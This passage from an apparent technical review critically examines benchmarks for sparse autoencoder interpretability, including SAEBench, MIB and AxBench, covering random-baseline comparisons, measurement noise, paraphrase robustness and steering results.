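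Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

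The partly random autoencoders scored close to the fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on description scores, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests don't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders.

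The closest matches come from the soft-frozen version, and calling it "near random" understates how much it can learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen directions can therefore align with something in the data about 30 times more closely than random ones would, so they may have learned a good deal.

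The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and some of the scores separated them from the trained autoencoders. For one common design, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. For another, the causal editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to about 0.6 with either one frozen. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had description scores above 0.7. Sparse probing separated the frozen and trained versions least well. In one comparison, the frozen-decoder version matched the trained autoencoder at 0.70, and the frozen-encoder version scored 0.65. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

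As with the mutual information scores, an extractor can score well on explained variance by keeping most of the information, even if it divides that information into the wrong units. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the directions they recovered were common ones.

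### An audit of SAEBench

SAEBench is a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders that includes the scores above. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) audited six SAEBench measures, checking whether they give consistent results when repeated, distinguish between autoencoders, and agree with the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two of the six did badly throughout. Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the features whose loss most damages a classifier for, say, one profession, and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. Spurious Correlation Removal trains a classifier on data in which, for example, all doctors are male, and measures how much deleting the gender features reduces the bias. With 500 deletions, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, so an untrained autoencoder would score higher than a trained one. On artificial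 data with 16,384 known features, the correlation between Spurious Correlation Removal and the quality of the dictionary was 0.65 with 10 deletions and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deletions, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either score.

Sparse probing did better, correlating with dictionary quality at 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts that the autoencoders could be expected to capture. But it stops being useful when scores are close to the maximum. With 16 features per concept, almost every autoencoder was over 99 per cent accurate on single features, even though their dictionaries matched the true one to very different degrees. A variant called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable measure overall.

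The description score and causal editing both need real language, so they couldn't be part of the artificial test. They passed only the consistency checks, and nobody has used such a test to show that a higher description score means better features.

Chanin also reran each measure five times on the same autoencoder to find the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise. This threshold was 0.016 for description scores and 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 on both measures, which by this standard is probably real for description scores but could be chance for sparse probing. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different autoencoders and perhaps different numbers of features, and because the thresholds don't include the variation from training an autoencoder again.

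That variation is large when the autoencoders are similar. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. The variants differed by clearly more than the noise on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs, so when a developer trains each variant once and reports the best, the result is mostly due to luck.

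None of these scores tests whether a feature stays active when someone rewords the text. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (September 2026) tested this for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each activation. They varied $k$ and dictionary size separately on GPT-2. As $k$ rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction would make rare features less reliable.

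Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to near-ties at the cut-off. With the largest dictionary and $k = 128$, the last feature kept and the first one dropped differed by less than 0.01 in more than half of the examples, so a small change in wording could swap them. Extra training that keeps active features ranked above their close competitors raised the survival rate by about 9 percentage points. The survival rate is an imperfect measure, because a feature that tracks a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes the word, and "rare" features in one autoencoder may differ in kind from those in another. But explanations need features that survive paraphrasing. If "deadline" and "due date" activate different features, an explanation of a sentence that uses one term won't apply to a paraphrase that uses the other.

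### Comparing features on a common task

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), compare different kinds of features on the same tasks. They begin with a hypothesis about an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. To add 17 and 25, for example, a model might store whether to carry a one. They then run the model on "17+25", but set the features thought to hold the carry to the values they take for "30+47", which has no carry. If the hypothesis is right and those features do hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

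The same procedure learns which neurons, PCA directions or autoencoder features to swap. Only the feature extractor changes, as the split between extractor and explainability method calls for. The two reference points are swapping the whole activation vector and distributed alignment search, which trains new directions specifically to pass the test. The table gives averages over layers for Gemma-2-2B.

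| Features | Position of the correct answer in a science question | Continent of a city | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 75 | 57 |
| Neurons | 63 | 66 | 53 |
| PCA | 64 | 63 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 54 | 64 | 49 |
| Whole vector | 43 | 48 | 49 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. Their tables strongly support this, since the autoencoder's average is lower than the neurons' in all 16 comparisons across tasks and models. They also write that autoencoder features are the worst "across the board" apart from the whole vector, but this is an overstatement, because the autoencoder beats PCA in ten of the 16 comparisons.

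Distributed alignment search's win is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its features from the hypothesis itself. The score counts correct swaps, regardless of how many features were swapped or whether anyone could describe them, so the benchmark is better for finding where information is than for testing whether a person could use it. For example, a set of several hundred neurons can carry the right information and still be useless in an explanation.

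A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. None of the features located the carry convincingly. Gemma's results were at chance and Llama's were only slightly better, so these models may not carry ones at all. The carry might also be stored non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear extractors substantially improved results on this part of the benchmark. But a flexible extractor trained to pass the test might partly compute the answer itself, so running the same extractors on a random model would be a useful check.

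### Steering, and features with the wrong label

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested features on two practical tasks: detecting a concept in a text, and steering a model to write about it. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma models from the published descriptions of autoencoder features. The simplest competing method was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as the feature's direction. The training set was small, with 144 examples per concept.

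For steering, a language model gave each output separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so an output that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence still scores 0 if it ignores the instruction.

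Autoencoders did poorly at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection and also beat autoencoders at steering. Asking the model to mention the concept steered it best, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues conclude that autoencoders aren't competitive, which seems right for anyone who already knows which concept they want and can collect examples of it. But autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might find concepts nobody thought to look for, and neither task tests that.

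The steering result also depends on the descriptions. If a feature really represents baseball but its published description says "team sports", steering with it may produce baseball and get a low rating. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled each feature with the tag, such as "baseball", whose posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange activated it most reliably. With these labels, the steering scores came close to those of LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better. The gap between features and prompts mostly closed on the score for including the concept.

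Jørgensen and Hansen changed more than the labels, though. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags on each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Prompting also improved, so the new concepts were probably easier. They also tested the original published labels on the features their procedure had selected. These features steered better than randomly chosen features with the same kind of label, so selection accounts for part of the gain. Measuring the effect of the descriptions alone would require steering with the same features at the same strengths and judging each output separately against the old and new labels.
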